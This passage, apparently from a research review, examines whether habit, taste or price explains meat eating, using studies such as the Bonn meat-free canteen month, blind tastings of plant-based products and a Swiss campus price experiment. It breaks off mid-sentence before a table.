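Even so, the study gives a reason to be careful with people's explanations for what they eat. In a pilot survey, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good. If the main result is right, taste had little influence on how much the most regular popcorn eaters ate.

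### Repetition or past reward

Psychologists disagree about what a habit is. On one account, it is a record of how rewarding an act has been. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) instead offers a model in which repetition alone strengthens a habit, whether or not the person liked the result.

The difference is easiest to see in how each account updates the strength of a tendency to take the chicken:

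$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \eta\,(r - Q) \qquad\qquad H_{\text{new}} = H + \eta\,(c - H)$$

In the first equation, $Q$ is the stored value of taking the chicken, and $r$ is how rewarding it was this time. Researchers call this model-free reinforcement learning because it uses only past rewards, without a model of what the act will lead to. In the second, $H$ is the strength of the habit, and $c$ is 1 if she took the chicken and 0 otherwise. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets how much one lunch changes the total.

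Suppose that $Q$ and $H$ are both 0.8, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the woman has gone off chicken so completely that eating it is now worth 0 to her. Neither $Q$ nor $H$ has changed when she next reaches the counter, so both accounts predict that habit will push her towards the chicken, and a devaluation test can't tell them apart. If she eats the chicken, though, the habit weakens on the reward account, where $Q$ drops to 0.72, and strengthens on the repetition account, where $H$ rises to 0.82.

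Her habit can change, because the model also includes a goal-directed system that responds to what she wants now. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated a learner with two possible actions. For the first thousand trials, one action produced a reward half the time and the other never did. Then the rewards switched. The goal-directed system soon favoured the newly rewarded action, but the habit system kept favouring the old one until the learner had chosen the new one consistently for some time.

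The two accounts differ on what an observer can infer from a meat habit. If habits form because the behavior was rewarding, the woman's habit is evidence that she used to enjoy chicken, though perhaps not that she still does. If repetition alone is enough, her habit may not be evidence that she ever enjoyed it. She would have formed the same habit if she had taken the chicken every day only because it was the default.

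In The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), Ludvig traces the idea that repetition alone can form a habit to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of exercise". Under this law, animals and people tend to repeat what they have done before. Thorndike's "law of effect", the principle that rewards strengthen behaviour, became much better known.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repetition affects people's choices apart from reward. Over several days, people were trained to choose between symbols, and the study independently varied how often they picked each symbol and how much it paid. In the final test, people preferred symbols that paid more, but also those they had picked more often. We converted the study's log-odds coefficients into probabilities. Starting from an even choice,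 a difference of one standard deviation in payment raised the chance of picking a symbol to about 91%, while a difference of one standard deviation in past repetition raised it to only about 56%.

Repetition also had a small effect in a second task that offered no rewards, shifting an even choice to roughly 54 to 46. In both tasks, people rated the symbols they had picked more often no higher than the others. Repetition therefore seems to have changed what they chose without making them like it more, as the model predicts. However, a planned comparison of models favoured one based on reward alone, and only a later, unplanned comparison favoured one that combined reward with repetition.

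### Failures to produce habits in people

If extensive training creates habits in rats, it should be able to create them in people too. By 2018, only one human experiment had shown this. Participants who had trained for three days to press keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack even after they had just eaten their fill of it, whereas those who had trained for one day pressed less.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar result and failed each time. In one experiment, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and another had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and found that longer training made no difference to whether people still pressed the pedal for that side.

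Two of the other attempts repeated the snack experiment. In the second, people trained for three days pressed a key more than 11,000 times on average, compared with about 2,100 times for people trained for one day. After eating as much as they wanted of one snack, both groups cut back on pressing for it by similar amounts. The longer training made people more likely to say that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. A person can therefore report that an act has become more automatic and still do it less when its result loses its appeal. This is a problem for studies that measure meat habits by asking people how automatic their meat eating is.

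These failures have several possible explanations. Three days may be too short, given how long everyday habits take to form. The tests may also make people think about what they are doing, so that they override a habit they would have followed in a less artificial setting. Or habits may have only a moderate influence on what people do. De Wit and colleagues point out that even a successful test would be ambiguous, since people who keep responding may have a strong habit or may just be bad at adjusting to new goals.

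Later researchers have had some success by making people respond quickly. According to Nebe and colleagues, experiments suggest that people can't override a habit when they have less than about 600 milliseconds to respond. A person in a canteen queue usually has much longer to decide. Nebe and colleagues also reproduced the original effects of four established laboratory habit tasks. But across these and two new tasks of their own, people who seemed more habitual on one task did not tend to seem more habitual on the others. The results also did not match people's reports of their everyday habits. It is therefore unclear whether the tasks measure the same thing.

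Evidence from daily life is not much stronger. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, concludes that laboratory animals commonly keep up habits that no longer serve their goals, but that people in real-world settings do not reliably do so. People may still have habits that fit their goals. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) found that habitual responses come to mind regardless of a person's goals, but can also work with them. The woman may both want the chicken and reach for it out of habit, and her lunches would look the same if only one of these were true.

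### A month without meat in Bonn

In May 2023, one of three student canteens at the University of Bonn stopped serving meat for a month. It offered two vegetarian dishes, while the other two canteens kept the usual choice of one meat dish and one vegetarian dish. In *Tastes Better than Expected*, Klatt and Schulze-Tilling (2024) analysed 276,673 purchases from February to July to see what guests did during the month and after the meat came back.

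On average, taking away the meat had no significant effect on how often regular guests came to the canteens, but those who had eaten a lot of meat came less often and those who had eaten little came more often. In the two months after the meat returned, meat dishes' share of sales at the canteen that had removed them was 7% to 12% lower than before, relative to the change at the other two canteens.

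Part of that fall came from changes in who ate there. To separate this from changes in what people chose, Klatt and Schulze-Tilling used payment cards to follow 4,513 regular guests and compared each person's choices with their earlier ones. Guests who normally ate at the canteen that held the meat-free month became 1.6 percentage points less likely to choose meat, a relative fall of about 4% from their earlier rate of about 42%.

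If guests chose meat purely out of habit, they should have gone back to choosing it almost as soon as it returned to the same counter. Regulars came to a canteen on about 28% of weekdays, or only five or six lunches in the month. That is too few to form a strong vegetarian habit and, if Wood and Neal are right, too few to weaken an old meat habit much. The results roughly fit this prediction in the first two weeks, when the estimated effect was close to zero.

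But guests who like meat would also return to it as soon as they could. Klatt and Schulze-Tilling did nothing to make meat less appealing, so their study can't separate habit from liking the way a devaluation test can.

Habit also doesn't easily explain why guests chose meat less often than expected over the following six weeks. If the month had weakened their meat habit, the effect should have been largest when meat returned, then faded as they ate it again.

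The economic theory of habit makes the same prediction, though economists mean something different by the word. In models that build on work by George Stigler and Gary Becker in 1977, eating a food adds to a "habit stock", which makes the person want more of it later. A simple version is

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,S_t + m_t$$

where $S_t$ is the stock in week $t$, $m_t$ is how much meat the person eats that week, and $\delta$ is the share of the stock that wears off each week. The person still weighs up what she wants, and past meals affect her choice by changing how much she wants meat. Unlike a cue that triggers an act, this kind of habit would respond if she stopped enjoying the food.

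Suppose 10% of the stock wears off each week and a guest eats no meat for four weeks. Her stock falls to about 66% of its usual level. If she then eats meat as before, the shortfall shrinks from 34% to about 15% after eight weeks. The economic model therefore also predicts that her appetite for meat will be weakest when she first goes back to it.

Learning could explain the delay better. Someone who discovers that she likes the canteen's bean burger can act on this only when it is next on the menu. This reading is tentative, because the weekly estimates are imprecise. If repetition caused the effect, we would also expect it to grow steadily with the number of meat-free lunches, but it was largest among guests who came three to six times during the month and smaller among those who came more often. However, many of the most frequent visitors already ate little meat, so they had less room to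 change.

Guests' own explanations also point to learning. Among survey respondents who normally ate at the meat-free canteen and had visited it during the month, 54 people, or 19%, thought that they now chose vegetarian dishes more often. They could give several reasons:

| Reason | Share of the 54 |
|---|---|
| They had discovered new vegetarian dishes that they found tasty | 67% |
| The vegetarian selection had improved | 39% |
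| Eating vegetarian was becoming a habit | 31% |
| They had started eating meat elsewhere and stuck to it | 11% |
| More students were eating vegetarian | 9% |
| Their friends were eating more vegetarian food | 9% |

The second reason shows that these answers are not fully reliable. The canteen had already served 84% of the later vegetarian dishes before May, so the selection had hardly changed. Some guests probably thought the food had improved when they had only just tried it. The answers about habit refer to a new habit of eating vegetarian food, so they don't show that habit had kept people eating meat.

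In the wider survey of 902 guests from all three canteens, 54% wanted a vegetarian month every year. Much of this support came from people who already ate only vegetarian food at the canteen, 83% of whom were in favour. Support was about 13% among guests who said the month had not led them to eat less meat. But 63% of those who thought they had cut down were in favour, which suggests that some people who eat meat when the canteen serves it would be happy for it to stop doing so for a while.

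### A devaluation test with meat

Researchers have found that people who describe their meat eating as automatic tend to eat more meat, but this does not show that it is a habit in the strict sense. That would require evidence that people keep choosing meat in a familiar setting when they no longer want it. The popcorn study comes closest, but it did not involve meat or test what people choose.

Researchers could run an experiment in an ordinary canteen with people who usually take the chicken. They would first measure how automatic the choice feels to these people, without counting how often they make it. Shortly before lunch, half would eat chicken until they wanted no more, and the other half would eat the same amount of lentil curry, so that both groups were equally full but put off different dishes. Everyone would then order lunch before tasting any of it, either at the usual counter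 or from the same menu in an unfamiliar room.

People who have just eaten chicken should order less of it at both the usual counter and in the unfamiliar room if their choices are goal-directed. If habit is at work, those with a strong habit should still order chicken at the usual counter but switch to the curry in the unfamiliar room. The researchers would need to check that these people now want the curry more than the chicken, because someone who still prefers chicken might order it again for that reason rather than out of habit.

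Researchers could instead try to put people off chicken by telling them how farmers raise the birds. This would test more directly whether habit stops people from acting on their moral attitudes, but the result would be harder to interpret. Someone who says she no longer wants the chicken and then orders it may be following a habit, or she may have told the researchers what she thought they wanted to hear.

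## Testing taste, and whether substitutes that match meat replace it

People who choose chicken every day may do so because they like it, whether or not it is also a habit. Researchers can test how much taste matters by offering a substitute that tastes as good and seeing whether people still prefer the meat. Most people like most kinds of meat better than the substitutes now on sale, so taste probably explains a good deal of why they choose meat. But people's beliefs about a food also change how it tastes, and in most studies the majority still pick meat when researchers tell them that the substitute costs the same and tastes as good.

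### Blind and informed tastings

In a blind tasting, people don't know which food they are eating. If they prefer the beef burger to the soy burger, they must be responding to flavour, smell, texture or look, unless they have guessed which is which. In an informed tasting, people know what each sample is, as they would in a canteen or at home, so their ratings also reflect what they think of the food. Researchers can estimate how much difference this knowledge makes by running both kinds of test on the same foods.

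Tastings can also be used to test either whether people can tell the meat from the substitute or which one they like more. If the woman in the canteen tasted chicken and soy many times and identified them correctly only half the time, she would be doing no better than guessing. But she might tell them apart every time and still prefer the soy.

Rethink Priorities notes that supporters of plant-based meat often aim for a product that nobody can distinguish from meat, though it is unclear how many people want this. In one survey, 1,039 Germans rated how substitutes should taste on a scale from 0 (identical to meat) to 100 (not at all like meat). The average was 46, and answers varied widely.

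### What people prefer when they don't know

*Open-source benchmarking of plant-based and animal meats* (Van den Bedem, Kuhl and Cotto, 2026) reports one of the largest blind tastings so far, run by NECTAR, a project of the US organisation Food System Innovations. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 2,684 meat eaters at restaurants in San Francisco and New York tried 121 plant-based products and a best-selling meat product in each of fourteen categories. Staff served the samples as simple dishes, such as a hot dog in a bun. About 100 people rated each product from 1 (dislike very much) to 7 (like very much).

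The meat products scored 5.7 on average, the best plant-based product in each category 5.0, and plant-based products as a whole 4.3. The gap between the meat and its best substitute was 2.0 points for bacon and 1.5 for steak, but only 0.3 for burgers, 0.2 for chicken nuggets and 0.1 for unbreaded chicken fillets. Of the 103 people who compared the best imitation fillet with real chicken breast, 40% liked the chicken more, 32% liked the imitation more and 28% liked them equally. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

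How far taste can explain someone's choice of meat therefore depends on the alternatives. If the canteen served the best imitation fillet next to the chicken, most people would have little reason to choose the chicken for its flavour alone. Flavour would give them much more reason to choose bacon over imitation bacon.

Sales follow a similar pattern. Plant-based products had about 14% of US sales of burgers and minced meat, where they did well in the tastings, and less than 1% of sales of bacon and hot dogs, where they did badly. We would expect this if taste affects what people buy, but companies may also have put more work into the flavour of burgers because more people were already buying plant-based ones. Taste can't be the only influence, since nearly half the tasters liked a plant-based burger at least as much as the beef one, far more than 14%. Price and availability probably account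 for some of the difference.

Food System Innovations helped pay for the study, and one of its three authors works for NECTAR, which wants substitutes to succeed. But the results favored meat. Van den Bedem and colleagues compared meat with the leading substitute on five ratings in each category, for 70 comparisons in all. Meat was clearly ahead in 59, and the substitute in none.

The tasters also said what usually motivates their purchases. Those who named animal welfare rated their willingness to buy the meat about half a point higher than their willingness to buy the substitutes. The gap was 1.1 to 1.4 points among those who named taste, price or familiarity. People who cared about animals may have eaten more substitutes in the past and grown used to the flavour, in which case their concern for animals had changed what they like. They can't simply have been favouring the plant-based samples,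 since nobody knew which sample was which.

### Meatballs with coloured flags

*The meatball matchup* (St. Pierre, Koosis and colleagues, 2026) describes an informed tasting at a single lunch in a Stanford University dining hall, where 116 diners each rated the taste of four meatballs on a five-point scale. Two were commercial plant-based products, one was Wagyu beef and one was the dining hall's own mixture of beef and mushroom. Of the diners, 77% gave the two beef products a higher combined score than the two plant-based ones. The beef products both averaged about 3.5, and the plant-based ones 2.8 and 2.3.

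The university labels its vegetarian food, so each meatball carried a red or green flag showing whether it contained meat. The 77% may therefore partly reflect diners' expectations. Flavour must still explain much of it, because NECTAR's tasters also preferred real meatballs without knowing which they were. About 40% of those tasters liked a plant-based meatball at least as much as the real one, compared with 23% at Stanford. The flags might have caused some of that difference, but so might the different recipes, rating scales and diners.

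The diners also rated how much eight factors influence their choice between animal and plant-based meat in the dining hall, from 0 to 100:

| Factor | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Flavour | 82 |
| Texture | 65 |
| Familiarity and comfort | 60 |
| Health and nutrition | 53 |
| Availability | 50 |
| Climate and sustainability | 28 |
| Animal welfare | 25 |
| Social and cultural norms | 24 |

These scores don't show that the students care three times as much about flavour as about animals. The question was about lunch, and they answered it just after scoring four meatballs for qualities such as juiciness and chewiness, which would have brought flavour and texture to mind. They had also chosen to take a bowl of meatballs, and none of them was vegetarian. The low score for social norms is another reason for caution, because people often don't notice how much others influence them.

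The beef and mushroom meatball was only 45% beef by weight, yet diners found it as tasty as the all-beef one. Someone who says she eats meat for the taste may therefore be just as happy with half as much of it.

### Telling people what they are eating

Rethink Priorities describes four small experiments that compared blind and informed tastings. Knowing what the food was had no consistent effect across them.

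In a 2023 study by Sogari and colleagues, 175 Americans ranked four burgers, and half of them knew what each contained. The Impossible Burger, under the name "animal-like protein", came first in both groups. The Beyond Burger, under the name "pea protein", came third among people who didn't know what it was and last among those who did. The names may have affected the rankings, since "pea protein" doesn't sound much like a burger.

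Caputo and colleagues (2022) asked 86 Americans how much they would pay for the same kinds of burger. Those who knew what they were eating offered $0.91 more than those who didn't for the Impossible Burger, $0.22 less for the Beyond Burger and $0.77 less for the beef. With so few people, these differences could be due to chance.

Martin and colleagues (2021) had 102 French people compare a pork-style plant sausage with a meat one on a scale from −10 (strongly prefer the meat) to 10 (strongly prefer the plant version). Seeing the information on the packaging raised the average from −6.2 to −4.3, but people still clearly preferred the meat. In the fourth study, with 53 people, information had no clear effect.

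These studies give little support to the idea that people dislike substitutes mainly because of the label. They also show that a blind tasting can be a poor guide to how people rate a food at a meal.

### How beliefs and values change taste

The clearest evidence that beliefs affect taste comes from experiments that give people the same food with different descriptions. In *Affective Beliefs Influence the Experience of Eating Meat*, Anderson and Barrett (2016) gave 117 students two samples of the same organic beef jerky, but told them that one came from a farm where cows grazed outdoors and the other from a farm that kept cows in indoor pens. Students thought the "factory farm" jerky looked, smelled and tasted worse, and they were willing to pay 22% less for it. They also ate 8% less of it, which suggests that they weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However,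 the serving weighed only two grams, so the difference was less than a fifth of a gram.

In a second study, 248 passers-by each read one description and then tried some roast beef. Those who read about a factory farm liked the beef less than those who read about a humane farm. A third group read only about where shops sell the beef, and they liked it as much as the humane farm group did, so the difference came from the factory farm description making the beef taste worse. In a third study, students found ham saltier and greasier when they believed it came from a factory farm.

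This makes it harder to treat taste and moral attitudes as separate influences on meat eating. The woman in the canteen may enjoy her chicken partly because nothing at the counter reminds her how the bird lived. Her enjoyment is real, but she might enjoy the chicken less if she were thinking about the farm.

Other values can make meat taste better. Allen, Gupta and Monnier (2008), in *The Interactive Effect of Cultural Symbols and Human Values on Taste Evaluation*, proposed that people enjoy a food more when it symbolises something they value. They cite research linking red meat with power and inequality, and vegetables and grains with the opposites of these. To test the idea, they gave people either a beef sausage roll or a vegetarian one that tasted much like it. They told half of each group the truth about which roll they had and misled the other half.

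Mind Hacks' *Values, taste perception and psychological blind spots* (2008) describes an experiment in which tasters couldn't reliably tell a meat roll from a vegetarian one. People who valued social authority thought the roll was much worse if they believed it was vegetarian, whichever kind they had eaten. So when people say they eat meat because it tastes better, the taste may partly reflect what meat stands for. The values in this experiment were about power and status, though, not how people should treat animals.

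Anderson and Barrett found a similar effect with three different meats. Allen and Gupta (2004), in *Does the Cultural Image of a Food Affect Consumers' Impressions*, had earlier tested the symbolism idea on 75 students, who all ate imitation meat, though half believed it was real. These repetitions come from the same research groups as the main findings, so they do less than independent replications would to rule out a flaw in the methods. It is safer to conclude that beliefs can change how meat tastes than to rely on the size of either effect.

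### The price, taste and convenience hypothesis

If people eat meat for its price, taste and convenience, it seems to follow that they would give it up for a substitute that matched it on all three. This is the price, taste and convenience hypothesis. Supporters compare the switch to cars replacing horse-drawn carriages, which happened because people wanted transport and had no particular attachment to horses.

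Jacob Peacock wrote Rethink Priorities' review of the hypothesis and published a revised version in the journal *Appetite* in 2026 with the same overall conclusion. He argues that most people who eat meat today would keep eating mainly meat even if plant-based versions matched it.

Peacock first questions the premise that price, taste and convenience mainly determine people's food choices. Supporters of the premise often cite three US surveys, but respondents in all three rated health or nutrition above convenience. This objection has weakened because convenience overtook healthfulness in 2026 in one of the three, the International Food Information Council's annual survey.

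His other objections still apply. The surveys relied on people's own view of what influences them and offered only a handful of factors to choose from. They also report averages, which can hide what matters most to a given person. For example, someone who avoids pork for religious reasons won't buy a pork sausage however cheap, tasty and convenient it is.

Supporters of plant-based meat often reply that hardly anyone believes the hypothesis in this strong form. On a weaker version, substitutes must match meat on price and taste before many people will buy them, but people must also know the products and think they are healthy. This reply is partly right, but supporters have sometimes encouraged the stronger reading. In 2019, for example, the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to meat, suggested that plant-based meat could compete on price, taste and convenience and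 "just remove animals from the equation altogether".

The two versions make very different predictions. Plant-based products account for only 1.7% of US retail sales of packaged meat and seafood, according to figures that St. Pierre and colleagues cite. If a perfect match raised that share to 25%, the weak version would look right and the strong version would be wrong. We could also conclude that price, taste and convenience had kept many meat eaters from switching, and that something else was keeping the rest.

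### Choosing between matched products

Researchers can't yet offer a substitute that matches meat in every respect, so they ask people to imagine one. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between products whose price and other attributes vary from one question to the next. Researchers can then estimate what people would choose if those attributes were equal.

The table shows five results from Peacock's review. In each case, the price was the same for both products.

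| Participants | What researchers said about taste | Chose the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | Nothing specific | 19% |
| US adults | The plant-based burger mimics the taste of meat | 27% |
| Canadians | All the burgers taste the same | 25% |
| Swedish hamburger eaters | The substitute is very meat-like | 11% |
| Meat eaters in 27 countries | Both taste equally good and are equally nutritious | 41% |

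The two US figures include people who chose meat grown from animal cells. The last figure comes from a simpler survey question, which followed questions about the environment and didn't offer the option of buying neither product. In that survey, 45% of the Swedes preferred the substitute, about four times the share in the Swedish choice experiment. More than half of respondents preferred it in seven countries, including 66% in Vietnam. Because the results are so sensitive to wording, none of these percentages is a reliable forecast.

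People may also choose meat less often in surveys than in real life. In one comparison that Peacock cites, 59% of the meals people chose hypothetically were meat-free, compared with 36% of the meals they bought. In most of these experiments a clear majority chose meat, and correcting for this tendency would make that majority larger.

The bigger problem is that people may not have believed the researchers' claim that the products tasted the same. In the Canadian study, only 8% thought that all the burgers would really taste the same, so the 70% who chose beef may simply have expected it to taste better.

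### The Dutch experiment

For *Preferences for Meat and Meat Alternatives in Different Meal Scenarios* (2026), Biesbroek, Klockenbusch and colleagues asked 272 Dutch adults in January 2022 to choose between meat, a meat replacer and legumes for two dinners, a pasta dish and a traditional meal of potatoes, meat and vegetables. The products varied in price, protein, health label, sustainability label, and whether they were organic or local.

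Their model gives each product a utility of the form

$$U = c + \beta_{\text{price}} \times \text{price} + \beta_{\text{health}} \times \text{health label} + \dots$$

The constant, $c$, measures how much people want a type of product for reasons that the listed attributes don't cover. Biesbroek and colleagues set it at 0 for meat. For the pasta dish, it was −0.51 for meat replacers and −0.91 for legumes.

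With all the listed attributes equal, people preferred meat to a replacer on average, but not by much. The log-odds of choosing meat were 0.51, so about 62% would pick it in a choice between just those two. If legumes were also available, about 50% would pick meat, 30% the replacer and 20% legumes. The results for the potato meal are nearly the same. Each extra euro lowered a product's utility by 0.47, so a replacer that cost about €1.09 (0.51 ÷ 0.47) less than the meat would have been equally popular.

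These averages combine people with very different preferences. For the pasta dish, the model divided participants into three groups. The largest, at 37%, would have paid €1.90 more for a replacer than for meat with the same attributes. Another 36% wanted the replacer to be €0.83 cheaper than the meat, and the remaining 27% wanted it to be €2.87 cheaper. Many participants therefore did not prefer meat when price, health and the other listed attributes were equal.

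Neither taste nor convenience was one of those attributes. About 78% of participants ranked meat as the tastiest of the three, so the constant partly reflects how much better they expected it to taste. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer meat for some reason besides price, health and sustainability, but that reason could simply be taste.

The participants were also unusual, because Biesbroek and colleagues included only people who had eaten meat, meat replacers and legumes in the previous three months. People who have never tried a replacer would probably want a larger discount. *Substitution patterns and price response for plant-based meat alternatives* (Jahn, Guhl and Erhard, 2024) similarly found overall that people get considerably more utility from meat than from plant-based alternatives, though a sizeable number still want the alternatives.

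### Why people might still choose meat

Suppose a canteen offers the woman chicken and an imitation chicken fillet at the same price, from the same part of the counter. She liked both equally in a blind tasting. If she still takes the chicken, several things could explain her choice.

She may doubt that the substitute is really as good as meat. One good tasting might not convince her that the next fillet will taste as good, or she may think that the imitation is less healthy. *The eyes eat first*, a study of labels on plant-based burgers, gives some support to the idea that people distrust the taste. Of all the labels tested, one from an independent body vouching for the taste had the greatest potential to increase the burgers' market share. If distrust is her reason, we can infer little about her values from her choice, and she might change it after a few good meals.

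A person may prefer meat because it is what she knows. Jahn and colleagues found that people who begin to consider one kind of plant-based meat are more likely to consider others, so some people may never seriously compare meat with a substitute. All the Dutch participants had recently eaten substitutes, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though 43% of them ate substitutes less than once every two weeks.

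Meat may also be part of how she sees herself or wants others to see her. Allen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this could affect how much she enjoys her food, so that a fillet she liked in a blind tasting would taste worse to her with a label on it. Taste and identity would then not be separate explanations.

Finally, she may value meat itself, much as someone might want an original painting rather than a copy that looks the same. She might feel that a family celebration calls for a real roast. Biesbroek and colleagues suggest that meat has this symbolic role in the traditional Dutch meal. Their averages don't support this, since the constant for replacers was slightly closer to zero for the potato meal (−0.44) than for the pasta. However, 30% of participants wanted a €4.35 discount to accept a replacer in the potato meal, a larger discount than any group wanted for the pasta.

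Given these possibilities, someone who picks chicken over a substitute that matches it perfectly may still care about chickens. The choice looks like an ideal test of moral concern because, if two dishes are equal in every other way, even slight concern for chickens should be enough to settle it.

But the choice shows only that her reasons for picking the chicken outweighed any concern she had. Suppose her choices give meat an advantage of 0.51 in log-odds, as in the Dutch experiment. She might have no concern for chickens and a mild attachment to meat of 0.51, or an attachment of 1.51 reduced by a concern of 1.00. Her lunches would be the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to change something that matters only to a person who cares about chickens, such as how the farm treated them, and see whether her choices change.

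## Testing price

If the canteen raised the price of chicken a little each week, the woman would eventually switch to the lentil curry. The price at which she switched would show how much more she would pay for chicken than for the curry, but not why she prefers it. That price would also depend on how much money matters to her, so a colleague with the same tastes and a higher salary might keep buying chicken for longer.

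Price is easy to change, and researchers have changed it in several canteens. Diners respond, but how much depends heavily on how the price changes and where else they can eat.

### How shoppers respond to prices

Economists describe these responses with elasticities. A food's own-price elasticity is the percentage change in how much of it people buy when its price rises by 1%. *Assessing Cross-Price Effects of Meat Alternatives* (Tonsor and Bina, 2023) uses US supermarket sales to estimate an own-price elasticity of −1.36 for pork. If the price of pork rose by 10%, people would buy about 14% less of it.

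A cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in how much people buy of one food when the price of another rises by 1%. Tonsor and Bina estimated an elasticity of 0.11 for pork purchases with respect to the price of plant-based meat, so if plant-based meat became 10% cheaper, people would buy about 1% less pork. Two foods are substitutes if the elasticity is positive and complements if it is negative. With complements, such as burgers and buns, a lower price for one increases sales of both.

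If price is what keeps people eating meat, plant-based meat should be a substitute for it. *Meet the meatless* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that plant-based meat was instead a complement to beef and pork in US sales from 2017 to 2020. The table shows how purchases of each meat change when the price of plant-based meat rises by 1%. The first row is taken from Rethink Priorities' report of the results. Asterisks mark estimates that are not distinguishable from zero.

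| Study | Beef | Pork | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | −0.003% | −0.003% | +0.008% |
| Tonsor and Bina | +0.010%* | +0.108% | −0.041% |

The two studies disagree about the direction of the effect for all three meats. Newer research suggests that there may be no single answer. In *Disaggregated Substitution Patterns Between Plant‐Based and Animal Meats*, Nouve, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the purchases of 136,553 US households and found that plant-based beef patties were substitutes for real beef patties, while plant-based bacon was a complement. In *Plant‐Based versus Conventional Meat in Food Away From Home Settings*, Caputo, Lusk and Blaustein‐Rejto (2025) also found a mix of substitutes and complements when people could choose several items at once from a menu.

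Some of the disagreement comes from which effects of a price rise economists count. When the price of beef rises, plant-based beef becomes cheaper by comparison, but a family that buys a lot of beef also has less left to spend on everything else. Budhathoki and McCluskey (2026), in *Demand Substitution Between Meat and Plant-Based Meat Alternatives Under Meat Taxes*, found that plant-based and conventional beef were substitutes when they excluded this loss of spending power. When they included it, the cross-price elasticities were negative, meaning that a higher price for one product reduced demand for the other. The first result is better evidence of whether people see the products as alternatives, and the second of what would happen to sales.

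People may also buy both plant-based and ordinary meat for reasons that have little to do with price. According to Food & Beverage Insider's *Will plant-based alternatives replace meat?*, Zhao and colleagues suggest that some shoppers want to compare the two, since spending on plant-based meat fell by 75% after a household's first purchase. Other households include both vegetarians and meat eaters, and a receipt doesn't show who ate which. In *Demand for Plant-Based Meat Alternatives and the Role of Habit Formation* (Neuhofer, Lusk and Ortez, 2025), households tended to buy plant-based and ordinary ground meat together, and those that had bought more ground beef in the past were less likely to choose the plant-based kind.

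The tiny cross-price figures don't by themselves show that meat eaters refuse to switch, because people buy so little plant-based meat. In Tonsor and Bina's data, the average person buys 0.294 pounds of beef a week and only 0.012 pounds of plant-based meat. With an own-price elasticity of −1.23, a 10% price cut would raise plant-based purchases by about 12%, or 0.0015 pounds. Even if all of that increase replaced beef, beef purchases would fall by just 0.5%, so the cross-price elasticity for beef could hardly exceed 0.05 at current sales.

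Another reason not to rely on these estimates is that most of them use price changes that shops made for their own reasons, which may coincide with other changes in what people want to buy. Bray, Stamatopoulos and Sanders (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities*, compared the usual method with a 35-week experiment at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. The average own-price elasticity was −0.34 in the stores where they experimented with prices and −1.97 in the stores where they only observed them. Controlling for promotions and other likely causes did not close the gap.

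### A price experiment on a Swiss campus

A canteen experiment avoids some of these problems. Researchers set the prices, and a diner usually buys one main dish, so choosing the vegetarian dish means going without the meat one. *Carrot, stick, or both?* (Salvi, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such experiments, which ran for six weeks in late 2024 at EPFL, a university in Lausanne.

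The researchers changed prices in four of the campus's twelve cafeterias, where meals normally cost between 6.1 and 16.3 Swiss francs. They tested three price changes over two weeks each. The first took 2.5 francs off vegetarian meals, the second added 2.5 francs to meals with meat or fish, and the third lowered vegetarian prices and raised meat and fish prices by 1.2 francs each. For each test, two cafeterias had the new prices in the first week and the other two had them in the second, a crossover design that lets each cafeteria serve as its own comparison. Caterers repeated each weekday's menu in both weeks, with occasional small changes. The experiment left out Tuesdays, when every cafeteria on campus serves only vegetarian food.

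The twelve cafeterias recorded 40,087 transactions during the experiment, including 20,218 in the four that changed their prices. Salvi and colleagues used those 20,218 to estimate the share of vegetarian meals, adjusting for the buyer and the date. The share was 0.410 at normal prices, 0.418 with the discount, 0.520 with the surcharge and 0.478 with both.

These shares can be turned into a rough price for the diners' preference for meat. At normal prices 59% of meals contained meat, so the log-odds of meat were ln(0.590/0.410), or 0.364. The surcharge brought them down to −0.080, a fall of 0.444, or 0.178 for each franc. If every franc has the same effect, the extra price on meat at which choices would split evenly is

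$$\frac{0.364}{0.444 / 2.5} \approx 2.0 \text{ francs}$$

The same steps give very different answers for the other two price changes:

| Price change | Vegetarian share | Log-odds of meat | Fall in log-odds per franc | Extra price for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.410 | 0.364 | – | – |
| 2.5 francs off vegetarian | 0.418 | 0.331 | 0.013 | 28 francs |
| 2.5 francs on meat | 0.520 | −0.080 | 0.178 | 2 francs |
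| 1.2 francs off and 1.2 on | 0.478 | 0.088 | 0.115 | 3 francs |

This arithmetic is only illustrative, especially the 28 francs, since no meal on campus cost that much. The discount's effect is indistinguishable from zero, so the data fit any figure from about 6 francs upwards, and it may be that no discount would produce an even split. The ranges are 1.6 to 2.9 francs for the surcharge and 2.2 to 5.5 for the combination. The surcharge and the combination could share a true value, but the discount's range doesn't overlap with the surcharge's.

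### Why the three figures disagree

A simple preference learner would predict nearly the same result all three times. It treats a one-franc cut in the price of the curry like a one-franc increase in the price of the chicken, because both change the price difference by one franc.

People may not treat surcharges and discounts alike. *Promoting Plant Based Food Choices* (2022) describes loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, part of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. A diner used to paying 10 francs for chicken may see a price of 12.50 as a loss, but a cheaper curry as only a gain. If we give each franc of surcharge a weight of 0.178 and each franc of discount a weight of 0.013, the combination should produce a vegetarian share of about 0.466, close to the 0.478 that Salvi and colleagues found. But a surcharge would then count more than thirteen times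 as much as a discount, which seems a lot for loss aversion alone to explain. The ratio falls to about three if the discount's true effect was at the top of its plausible range.

Diners could also avoid the surcharge by eating somewhere else. While it was in force, sales fell by 12.3% in the four cafeterias and rose by 14.9% in the other eight. Combining the changes in sales with the vegetarian shares gives a rough count of meals for every 100 sold at normal prices:

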